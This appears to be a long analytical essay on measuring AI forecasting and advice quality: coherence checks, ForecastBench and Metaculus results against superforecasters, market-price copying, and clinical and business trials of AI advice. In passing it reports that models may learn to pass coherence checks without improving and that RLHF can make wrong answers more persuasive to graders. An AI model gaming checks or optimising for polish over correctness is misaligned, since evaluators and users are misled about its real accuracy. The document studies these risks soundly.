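The gap between the forecasts and the truth can be far larger. In the earlier example, 90% of market-entry memos predicted a profit, but 40% of ventures made one. Each forecaster below gives the same two probabilities for every venture.

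| Forecaster | Profit | No profit | Total | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the memos | 90% | 10% | 100% | 0.49 |
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Contradicts itself | 45% | 60% | 105% | 0.24 |

The forecaster who believes the memos is perfectly coherent but by far the worst. Stricter checks wouldn't expose it, because any complete set of probabilities that obeys the rules of probability passes them all, even if it describes a world quite unlike ours. Xu and colleagues therefore advise treating coherence as a necessary condition at most, not as a way to rank forecasters.

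### Training for coherence

Developers could also fine-tune a model for coherence without external labels. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model repeatedly on its own corrected forecasts, much as game-playing programs improve by learning from their own search. They didn't test this, and they warn that a model might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. As a precaution, a second model could look for checks that the first is likely to fail.

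Such training could help a model use what it already knows. Suppose it gives a venture an 80% chance of profit when asked directly. Asked for details, it says that the warehouse has a 50% chance of opening on time, and that the chance of profit is 60% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Those answers imply

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35.$$

The model should probably lower its 80% estimate, since the detailed estimates took more thought. But it could become just as coherent by raising the detailed estimates until they implied 80%. Deciding which estimates to trust would require an outcome or other outside evidence.

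Coherence training is more clearly useful for connecting beliefs to actions. The models that bought produce for a simulated wholesaler often stocked far less than the demand they had forecast. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to make choices that follow from their own probabilities.

They wrote 200 short cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. In one, a university must decide whether to offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The university should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least

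$$\frac{100}{100+1000} \approx 9.1\%.$$

The researchers asked each model for a probability without mentioning costs, then presented the same case with the costs and asked for a probability and a decision. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same answer. The probability also shifted when the costs were included, although the evidence about the student hadn't changed.

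Each model was trained to give its own original probability and the action that probability implied. This made the models much more coherent, including on subjects absent from the training. After learning to write out the calculation, the three strongest contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases presented in familiar ways. Unfamiliar descriptions of the costs remained harder. When training had omitted a whole type of description, models that did not write out the calculation still erred in 16 to 43% of cases.

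Yamin and colleagues also taught the models to recognise when they lacked the information to decide. In half the cases of a second test, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail of similar length. Before training, models answering directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11 to 43% of cases. Afterwards, five of the six were right at least 93% of the time. The models learned this useful part of judgment without being told how any case turned out.

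But the measures "certify coherence rather than accuracy", as the researchers put it. Suppose a student has a 5% chance of dropping out and the model believes it is 20%. Acting on that belief means offering support, at an average cost of 95, compared with 50 for doing nothing. A model that held the same belief but ignored it and did nothing would do better. If the true chance were 60%, the error wouldn't change the best decision, because both probabilities are well above the 9.1% threshold. Training on which students dropped out could teach the model that 20% was too high. The datasets contained that information, but Yamin and colleagues deliberately kept it out of the training targets.

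## Do AI forecasters predict events or repeat the crowd?

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, so they need to be checked against events. Forecasting tournaments do this in public, and by late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate in them as the best people. Alexander (2026) goes slightly further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, which ask only whether something will happen. About a year earlier, models did much worse on questions that begin with an "if". Most of these AI forecasters come from start-ups that build research software around models from the large AI companies. Alexander estimates that the models without this software are about six months behind.

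A high score doesn't show how a system made its forecast. The system may have worked out for itself how likely an event is, or it may have found a betting price and returned it with small changes, in which case it mostly borrowed the traders' judgment.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed it to prevent leakage by asking only about events that hadn't happened when the forecasts were due. It now releases 500 questions every two weeks, split evenly between two kinds.

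Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with public data. One was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later, and another was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual. The market questions come from Metaculus, Polymarket and two similar sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date. Dataset and market questions each count for half of the overall score.

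The two kinds of question test different skills. Someone who knows how rarely swimming records fall in a given month can answer the McIntosh question quite well without knowing anything about her rivals. There is no comparable base rate for the fighting between India and Pakistan, so a forecaster has to weigh what is unusual about the situation. The Institute therefore considers market questions the better test of human-like forecasting skill.

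The benchmark compares AI systems with the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The newest systems have answered none of those questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. For a market question, it takes the forecast's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions from the human round that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a margin of −0.0173 (lower is better). The benchmark calculates each AI system's margin in the same way, using the questions that system answered.

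This comparison is fair if beating the market by a given amount was about as hard in 2024 as in 2026. It may have become harder, because AI systems now trade on these markets and the price reflects their forecasts. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. It compares the superforecasters with the newest systems indirectly, through older AI models that took part in between.

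### The July 2026 result

In the original study, superforecasters clearly beat every model, and the best models did about as well as the median forecast of people with little or no forecasting experience. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, where lower is better. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. Extending the trend, they expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

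The announcement came slightly sooner, in July 2026, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The figures were 16% and 15% for two entries from xAI and 14% for Google DeepMind's. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy by the usual standards. But a system somewhat worse than the superforecasters could easily produce a figure of 14% too, so a "statistically indistinguishable" result doesn't establish that the two are equally accurate.

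AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 entries were ahead of them on a preliminary ranking of those questions. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

The Institute cautioned that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead. It also promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would remove the biggest weakness. No results from that round had appeared by early December.

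### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving professionals and bots the same questions in the same weeks. In its spring 2026 tournament, as Metaculus describes it, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions. They had three days for each and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on 198 other questions, so a bot couldn't join the team through luck on the shared ones. It then compared the team's combined forecast with the professionals'. For an event that happens, the bots' score is

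$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}.$$

A negative score means the professionals gave a higher probability to what happened. The last column below shows what each average would mean for a forecast on a yes-or-no question if the professionals had given 60% to an event that then happened.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' forecast if professionals say 60% |
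|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given | 59.8% |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The professionals were still ahead by 0.26 points a question, but the p-value was 0.935, so the sample gives practically no evidence of a real difference. The change since spring could easily be chance too, but the improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 was far too large to be chance.

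Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and six placed in the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, as all 274 together scored −12.08, presumably because the weaker bots pulled the median away from the better ones.

Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't have reached these scores by copying them. But the bots could search the web and find odds on the same events elsewhere. The questions also resolved within a few months, so the tournaments provide little evidence about forecasts for the distant future.

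### What a market score measures

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants on its main leaderboard, Tournament, the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged.

The leaderboard reports scores on a scale called the Brier Index. If $B$ is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, the index is

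$$100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B}).$$

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index. One who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5, and therefore scores 50. An index of 51.5 is thus barely better than always saying 50%. The figures below are for market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
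| ForecastBench's own plain models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Copies the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Seeing the price improved the plain models' scores by about 16 points, but repeating it unchanged would have improved them by almost three more. On average, the models' adjustments to the price made their forecasts worse.

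But the 51.5 probably understates the models' judgment. ForecastBench gives them no news, and half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Many of those questions must have been nearly settled by events after the models' knowledge cutoffs. A sensible person who hadn't read the news for a year would do badly on them too. So the market price gave the models some news along with the traders' skill in interpreting it, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

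Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, which slightly overstates the result. The calculation compares each entry with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one in the question and more accurate. An entry that copied the older price exactly would have a Brier score about 0.008 worse than the newer price and could be counted among the 442. Dominus also compares entries with the older price and finds that 204 of the 273 on the leaderboard, about three quarters, score no better than a copier would. But the entries include plain models that ForecastBench runs itself, so neither count is strong evidence about the best systems.

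### Has anyone beaten the price?

On a simple test, 437 of the 527 entries were clearly behind the market, and only two, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, were clearly ahead. Even if none of the 90 entries that were not clearly behind had a real advantage, about two would come out clearly ahead by chance. After a standard correction for running so many tests, no entry had demonstrably beaten the market.

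Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve a test of their own, because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. Tested alone, Cassi's lead over the market price has a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters' lead has a p-value of 0.017. The argument is good for the superforecasters, who had earned their reputation in earlier tournaments. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Institute singled out its system for ranking so high on ForecastBench's market questions, and any luck behind that ranking is also in the data being tested. New questions would give a fairer test.

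If the lead is real, copying the market can't explain it, because even the fresher price would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a market's estimate of 36% was about right. The AI and human forecasters both started from the crowd's estimate, and the scores measure how much they improved on it.

Scores on this scale also shift over time, so comparisons across dates are unreliable. To turn a forecaster's margin over the market into an index, the benchmark adds back the market's average error on all resolved questions, and that average rose by 37% between April and August 2026. As a result, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, though they had made no new forecasts and their margin was still −0.0173. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April, reported a human lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on market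 questions. Those figures were correct then, but that 80.3 can't be reliably compared with Cassi's 76.6.

### Copying and agreeing

The Institute disclosed the copying problem well before this reanalysis. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues tried to explain why GPT-4.5, then eight months old, still outperformed newer models on market questions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. It returned the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. The Institute also explained from the start that models could see crowd forecasts on market questions, and it keeps a second leaderboard, Baseline, for models that can't see them.

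A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. If a market gives an event a 1% chance and a careful forecaster does too, the traders and the forecaster may both have read the news. Dominus found one anonymous entry among the top 30 with 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price, but so many questions were nearly settled that some of this agreement would occur without copying. The outside teams don't publish the instructions they give their models, so nobody else can check whether or how those models used the price.

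A better test is to mix a system's forecasts with the market's. Suppose the price misses the true probability by an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and a system copies the price but adds noise of its own with variance $\tau^2$. If the mixture gives the system a weight of $w$, its expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + w^2\tau^2,$$

which is lowest when $w$ is zero. A noisy copy can therefore never improve on the price. An independent forecaster can, even a less accurate one. If the price is typically off by 8 percentage points, the system by 10, and their errors are unrelated, the best mixture is off by about 6.2.

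*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that combines news search with several forecasts of each event. On questions from busy prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market consensus, but a mixture of the two was more accurate than the consensus alone. The system therefore had some information, or some way of interpreting it, that the market price did not reflect.

Betting profits also suggest that a bot is doing more than repeating the crowd, because a bot that only copies the market price has no reason to expect a profit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes a start-up founder who says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Founders whose bots lost money have less reason to publicize their results. Speed may also explain much of the profit, since a bot can check hundreds of small markets a week for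 mistakes that no person has had time to correct. Profits made this way are still evidence against pure copying, but they don't show that the bot would beat a market where many informed people had already traded.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but several of its objections are sound. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly revised their forecasts. They normally work in teams and update as news arrives, and earlier experiments found that teams forecast better than individuals. The Metaculus tournaments are less open to this objection because the professionals there can see and discuss one another's forecasts.

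The company also doubts that market questions test what the Institute says they do. Two of the Institute's own examples asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can do well on both by using sports statistics and climate records, much as it would on a dataset question. AI forecasters that lead on market questions therefore don't necessarily lead on novel events, because the published scores don't separate questions about novel events from those that past data can largely answer.

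Its third objection, about copying, relies on a *Financial Times* test of an AI system's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI matched but did not beat the market, and it cited market trackers as its starting point in its written reasoning. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

Good Judgment contrasts this with its own forecasters, who gave a rate cut in September 2025 a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but saying 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064, and a forecaster who is routinely certain will eventually be wrong and receive a much larger penalty. The company says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be much stronger evidence than one meeting.

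A system that starts from the crowd's estimate is also likely to share the crowd's mistakes. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one. The repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying than this one, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen.

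### Where the leading systems meet outcomes

These results are strong evidence that AI systems can judge how likely events are, at least over a few months and on questions with clear answers. They are much weaker evidence that a model can learn to do this from text alone, because information about outcomes can enter a forecasting system at several points.

xAI's entry is the simplest of those whose makers have described them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the company gave a preview version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, let it search the web and run code, and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent articles and filters them. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning before settling on a number. A third company, Torchcast,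 mixes commercial models with some it has trained itself.

A developer can also learn from outcomes without retraining any model. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* reports that most of the work behind its bot, which at the time ranked first of 163 in Metaculus's summer tournament, used questions that had already resolved. If a company tests 50 prompts on such questions and keeps the best, the model's forecasts then depend on past outcomes even though its parameters never change. The statistical corrections that *AIA Forecaster* applies for typical biases of language models may also depend on past outcomes, since a developer would normally need past results to know how large a correction to make.

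The language model at the centre of a forecasting system may also have been trained on forecasts whose outcomes are known. Researchers have published how they trained small models this way, but the large laboratories seldom disclose whether they do the same. When they don't, outsiders can't tell whether a commercial model's skill comes from reading text or from practice forecasts scored against outcomes.

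The software around the model seems to matter more than it used to. In mid-2025, a bot that used a single prompt placed second of 96 in Metaculus's tournament. By spring 2026, the best single-prompt bot placed 18th of 173, even with a newer model. Metaculus takes this as a sign that models have become better at using elaborate forecasting software. Single-prompt bots also did better when their models reasoned longer before answering, in all eight pairs Metaculus compared.

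*Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) argues that forecasting needs less judgment than its author had supposed, which bears on what the scores mean. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He has changed his mind, though he still thinks the models' judgment is generally worse. He argues that people often rely on judgment in place of analysis that would take them too long, whereas an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another.

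If he is right, a good tournament score partly shows that thorough research can replace judgment when there is something to research. Much of what such a system looks up is past outcomes, such as how often governments of a certain kind have fallen or how long similar trials have taken. Search then gives the model what its training text may have left out. Search would help less with the market-entry memo. A system could look up published figures on how long new branches survive, but the closest comparisons are in other companies' private files.

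### Testing the model alone

The Baseline leaderboard comes closest to measuring the model by itself, because models can't use search, extra training or other tools and don't see market prices. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores on its market questions were improving by 0.036 a year, more than twice as fast as on the Tournament leaderboard. So the models were getting better at forecasting without a price to copy. But we can't tell from the ranking how they learned, because a laboratory may have trained them on outcomes before ForecastBench tested them. The ranking also penalises models for not knowing recent news. The Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the leaderboard.

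Experiments that test the same model before and after training on outcomes isolate the effect of that training more cleanly. In the experiments described earlier, Qwen3-32B had almost no forecasting skill before the researchers trained it, while gpt-oss-120b already had some. But the companies that built the two models may already have used outcomes in some form to train them.

A stricter test would use a model trained only on text written before some past date, never rewarded for a correct forecast, and given instructions chosen without looking at any results. Its developers would then give it dated articles from the following months and ask what happened next. If it was well calibrated and could tell likely events from unlikely ones, imitating text, including any outcomes the text reported, would have been enough for this kind of judgment. A poor result would be harder to interpret. A model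 limited to old text has less to learn from and might fail because it reads and reasons badly, so the developers would need to check those abilities separately before attributing the failure to the missing outcomes.

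## Does expert-sounding advice work?

Forecasting tournaments compare each forecast with what happened, but most advice is never checked this way. Instead, an expert reads it and judges whether it looks right. A model trained on these judgments may learn which advice works, or only how good advice usually sounds.

The risk depends on how often the reader misses a mistake. Suppose half of a model's advice is wrong, and a grader approves everything except the mistakes they notice. They notice 30% of the mistakes when the advice is plainly written, but only 10% when it is fluent, confident and laid out like a professional's report.

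| Model's advice | Approval from a grader who only reads it | Approval from a grader who knows the result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% right, plain | 85% | 50% |
| 60% right, plain | 88% | 60% |
| 50% right, polished | 95% | 50% |
| 60% right, polished | 96% | 60% |

The first grader gives ten points for polish and three for ten more correct answers per hundred. Once the advice is polished, the same gain in accuracy earns only one point. Training would therefore favour polish and then provide little reward for improving anything else.

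### Style without substance

An early example is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which studied weaker models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human evaluators rated these models well because their answers were as fluent and confident as ChatGPT's, but the models got more facts wrong on automatic tests. Training on more examples brought their style closer to ChatGPT's, but copying a broad range of its answers did not improve their scores on a test of factual questions and sometimes lowered them.

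In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them. Similarly, the shopping chatbots described earlier got higher ratings while their customers' results got worse.

Newer models often sound less sure of themselves, but that can be style too. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska et al., 2026) compared seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 35 Polish physicians and psychologists. They all read fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, rated how well each person functioned, and decided whether that person needed constant or long-term help. The models averaged 41 on a measure of professed intellectual humility, compared with 29 for the experts.

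This humility wasn't detectably related to how consistent their decisions were. In both groups, the ratings of how well people functioned didn't significantly predict who would be granted help. Seven models are too few to rule out a relationship, and the cases had no correct answers. Still, a developer shouldn't take a model's expressions of doubt as evidence of careful judgment.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

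Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, provides some of the best evidence on whether experts' approval matches patients' results. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during a visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red warning before continuing, but they can ignore its advice.

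*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, the panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave.

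The patients' own reports were less clear. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to detect a difference this small reliably, and about 60% of the patients' reports were missing.

The physicians' ratings also had weaknesses. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a physician who sees only the notes can't tell whether a clinician forgot to examine a child's ears or forgot to write it down, so better records can look like better care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than they would by chance. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

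The measured reduction in treatment errors was even larger with AI graders, at 21.5% for GPT-4.1 and 19.1% for o3 (two other OpenAI models), compared with 12.7% for the physicians. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because an AI had already been checking the clinicians' notes as they wrote them. Both models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another, so a developer who tested an AI grader only against experts might not notice that it was too generous.

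### What happened to the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial focused on patients' results at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed results for 9,347 patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Other experts rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

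| Study | Experts' ratings of the notes, with the tool | Patients' results, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 13% fewer treatment errors (95% interval: 7% to 18%) | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3% without it (p = 0.23) |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher (25% to 134%) | Odds of treatment failure 23% lower (45% lower to 8% higher) |

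The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%). But the two groups had very different numbers of patients at some clinics, and the 23% reduction appears only after adjusting for clinic and clinician. That reduction is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. So the trial didn't find a clear difference, though a modest benefit remains quite possible and a large one is unlikely.

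The experts' ratings and the patients' results could both be right. The first study's figures imply about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If the tool prevented as many errors in the trial, and one in twenty of them would have caused a treatment failure within two weeks, it would have prevented about four failures per 1,000 patients, which is close to the trial's estimate. Even if it prevented 13 failures per 1,000, less than a fifth of the prevented errors would have caused one. Most of what the experts counted as errors would then have had no serious consequences within two weeks, though some might have had them later.

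The tool may also have had less effect because clinicians often didn't follow its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases. Penda's care was also already fairly good. An earlier system of automatic reminders and other improvements had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

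A few patients can also benefit greatly without much change in the average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch a child's condition she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Agweyu and colleagues say detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

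### Reading the notes or examining the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the opinions of doctors who had examined patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with those of doctors who had only read the notes. Health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A clinic doctor then examined and treated the patient, and afterwards judged the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

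The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the clinic doctors found an error in about 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The uncertainty interval for this difference, based on 450 patients, runs from a decrease of about four percentage points to an increase of two.

Academic doctors also read the notes for 59 patients. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because the clinic doctor had rated the original plan as especially harmful or the revised plan as much better or worse. The table gives both groups' ratings of the same patients, with approximate 95% intervals.

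| Effect of the model's feedback | Academic doctors, who read the notes | Clinic doctors, who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plans with an error | −16 points (−24 to −7) | −4 points (−13 to +6) |
| Share judged less harmful than the other plan | +25 points (+12 to +38) | −7 points (−30 to +16) |

The intervals overlap, so chance may explain some of the gap. It is also unclear which group was right. Much of the disagreement seems to be about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors expected the extra care the model recommended to help these patients more than the clinic doctors did. The academic doctors may have known more about the long-term risks, but the clinic doctors had met the patients and may have had reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work for them.

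Laboratory tests gave a more objective check on part of the advice. After the feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, and one was positive. About 11% of the patients eligible for screening had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases on average. With so few tests, the shortfall might be due to chance. Feedback also led the workers to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. Overall, the feedback didn't significantly improve how well treatment matched the test results.

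The health workers didn't filter out much of the less useful advice. About 53% of the model's suggestions would have brought their plans closer to the clinic doctor's, compared with 58% of the suggestions they followed. For ethical reasons, no patient was treated based on these plans, so the study can't show how the advice would have affected their health.

### The same advice with different results

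Business advice can also win approval without any evidence that it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), evaluators scored business plans written by a language model about as highly as plans from entrepreneurs applying to a leading start-up accelerator. The researchers had corrected the entrepreneurs' spelling and grammar, so mistakes in those don't explain the result. The evaluators could also distinguish between plans, since they scored plans from accepted applicants about 0.6 standard deviations above plans from rejected ones. But the accelerator's decisions were also expert judgments, made before anyone knew how the businesses would do.

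Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the other half a business guide, which almost nobody mentioned using. They then measured the businesses' revenue and profit in four surveys over about two months.

The table combines estimates from this version with percentages from the later journal article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The p-values come from the article's online appendix, in which Otis and colleagues corrected for running several tests.

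| Entrepreneurs | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Approximate change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | not given | 0.32 |
| Below-median performance beforehand | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | almost 10% worse | 0.02 |
| Above-median performance beforehand | +0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) | over 15% better | 0.09 |

The average result doesn't rule out a small benefit or a small harm. It also obscures a difference between weaker and stronger businesses that is unlikely to be due to chance (corrected p = 0.02). There is better evidence that the adviser hurt weaker businesses than that it helped stronger ones.

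Weaker and stronger entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice. A program trained on the adviser's answers couldn't predict which group a recipient belonged to. The groups differed in which suggestions they followed. Among weaker entrepreneurs, about 51% of those with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business, compared with 39% of those without it. Some stronger entrepreneurs found suggestions that suited their business, such as using another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

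This analysis of the texts was exploratory, but it suggests a serious limit to grading advice by reading it. An expert would probably have graded the two groups' advice similarly, even though the advice seems to have helped one group and harmed the other. A café owner who asks a chatbot how to attract customers may get four sensible suggestions and one poor one, and the result then depends on whether she can tell which one is poor.

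### Predicting what worked in the classroom

*Edustories* (Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts and models could tell which interventions had worked in real classrooms. It collected 1,492 accounts by 241 trainee teachers in Czech schools, each describing a pupil's difficult behaviour, what the teacher did about it and how it turned out. Education specialists then labelled each outcome as a lasting success, a short-term or partial success, or a failure.

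Five other experts rated how appropriate each intervention was in 310 of these cases. The researchers counted a positive rating as a prediction of lasting success and the most negative rating as a prediction of failure. This directly tested whether interventions that look right to experts tend to work. Six language models predicted the outcomes from the same kind of description.

The experts' accuracy ranged from 0.573 to 0.642, and the best model, Qwen3-30B, scored 0.580. The models were worst at distinguishing short-term from lasting success. On average, they classified 50% of the lasting successes correctly and 42% as short-term, while the experts classified 72% correctly. This matters for advice because a pupil who behaves for the rest of the lesson may be disrupting the class again a week later.

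Someone who always predicted lasting success may have scored about 0.62 on this test, better than every model and close to the best expert. The paper reports that 45% of the test cases were lasting successes, but the percentages in its error tables and the best model's overall score fit a share of about 62%. The tables also imply that the test cases included only about a dozen failures. The best expert identified none of them and Qwen3-30B identified five, but that is too few cases to tell which is better at identifying failures.

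The experts agreed with one another in about 83% of cases, far more often than they agreed with the recorded outcomes. Raters can therefore share a clear idea of good practice that is a poor guide to whether a particular intervention worked. Some of the mismatch may arise because the outcomes were based on the trainees' own accounts. Štefánik and colleagues tested no commercial models and none with more than 70 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

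### Where professional standards reflect outcomes

Professional standards often summarise what happened in earlier cases, so a model that learns to satisfy experts may learn what works without seeing any outcomes. Suppose treatment succeeds 70% of the time when it follows the standard and 40% of the time when it doesn't. A model that follows the standard half the time succeeds in 55% of cases. Training it on experts' approval could raise that to 70%. More of the same training wouldn't raise it further, because experts can't tell the 30% of treatments that will fail from the rest. If following the standard made no difference to success, training on approval wouldn't improve the success rate at all.

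The argument is strongest in the parts of medicine where trials have tested the standard treatment. Doctors treat high blood pressure because long trials found that treatment prevents strokes, a benefit that a 14-day study would miss. There is also some evidence that medical training as a whole reflects what works. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomized trial in which adding a doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria improved patients' outcomes.

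A medical standard can be a better guide than the outcome a developer happens to measure. At Penda, physicians judged that some patients had received inappropriate medicines. Of these patients, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate. Patients may have been more satisfied when they got the drugs they expected. A model rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere might learn to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics, whereas the medical standard also reflects the risk that bacteria become resistant.

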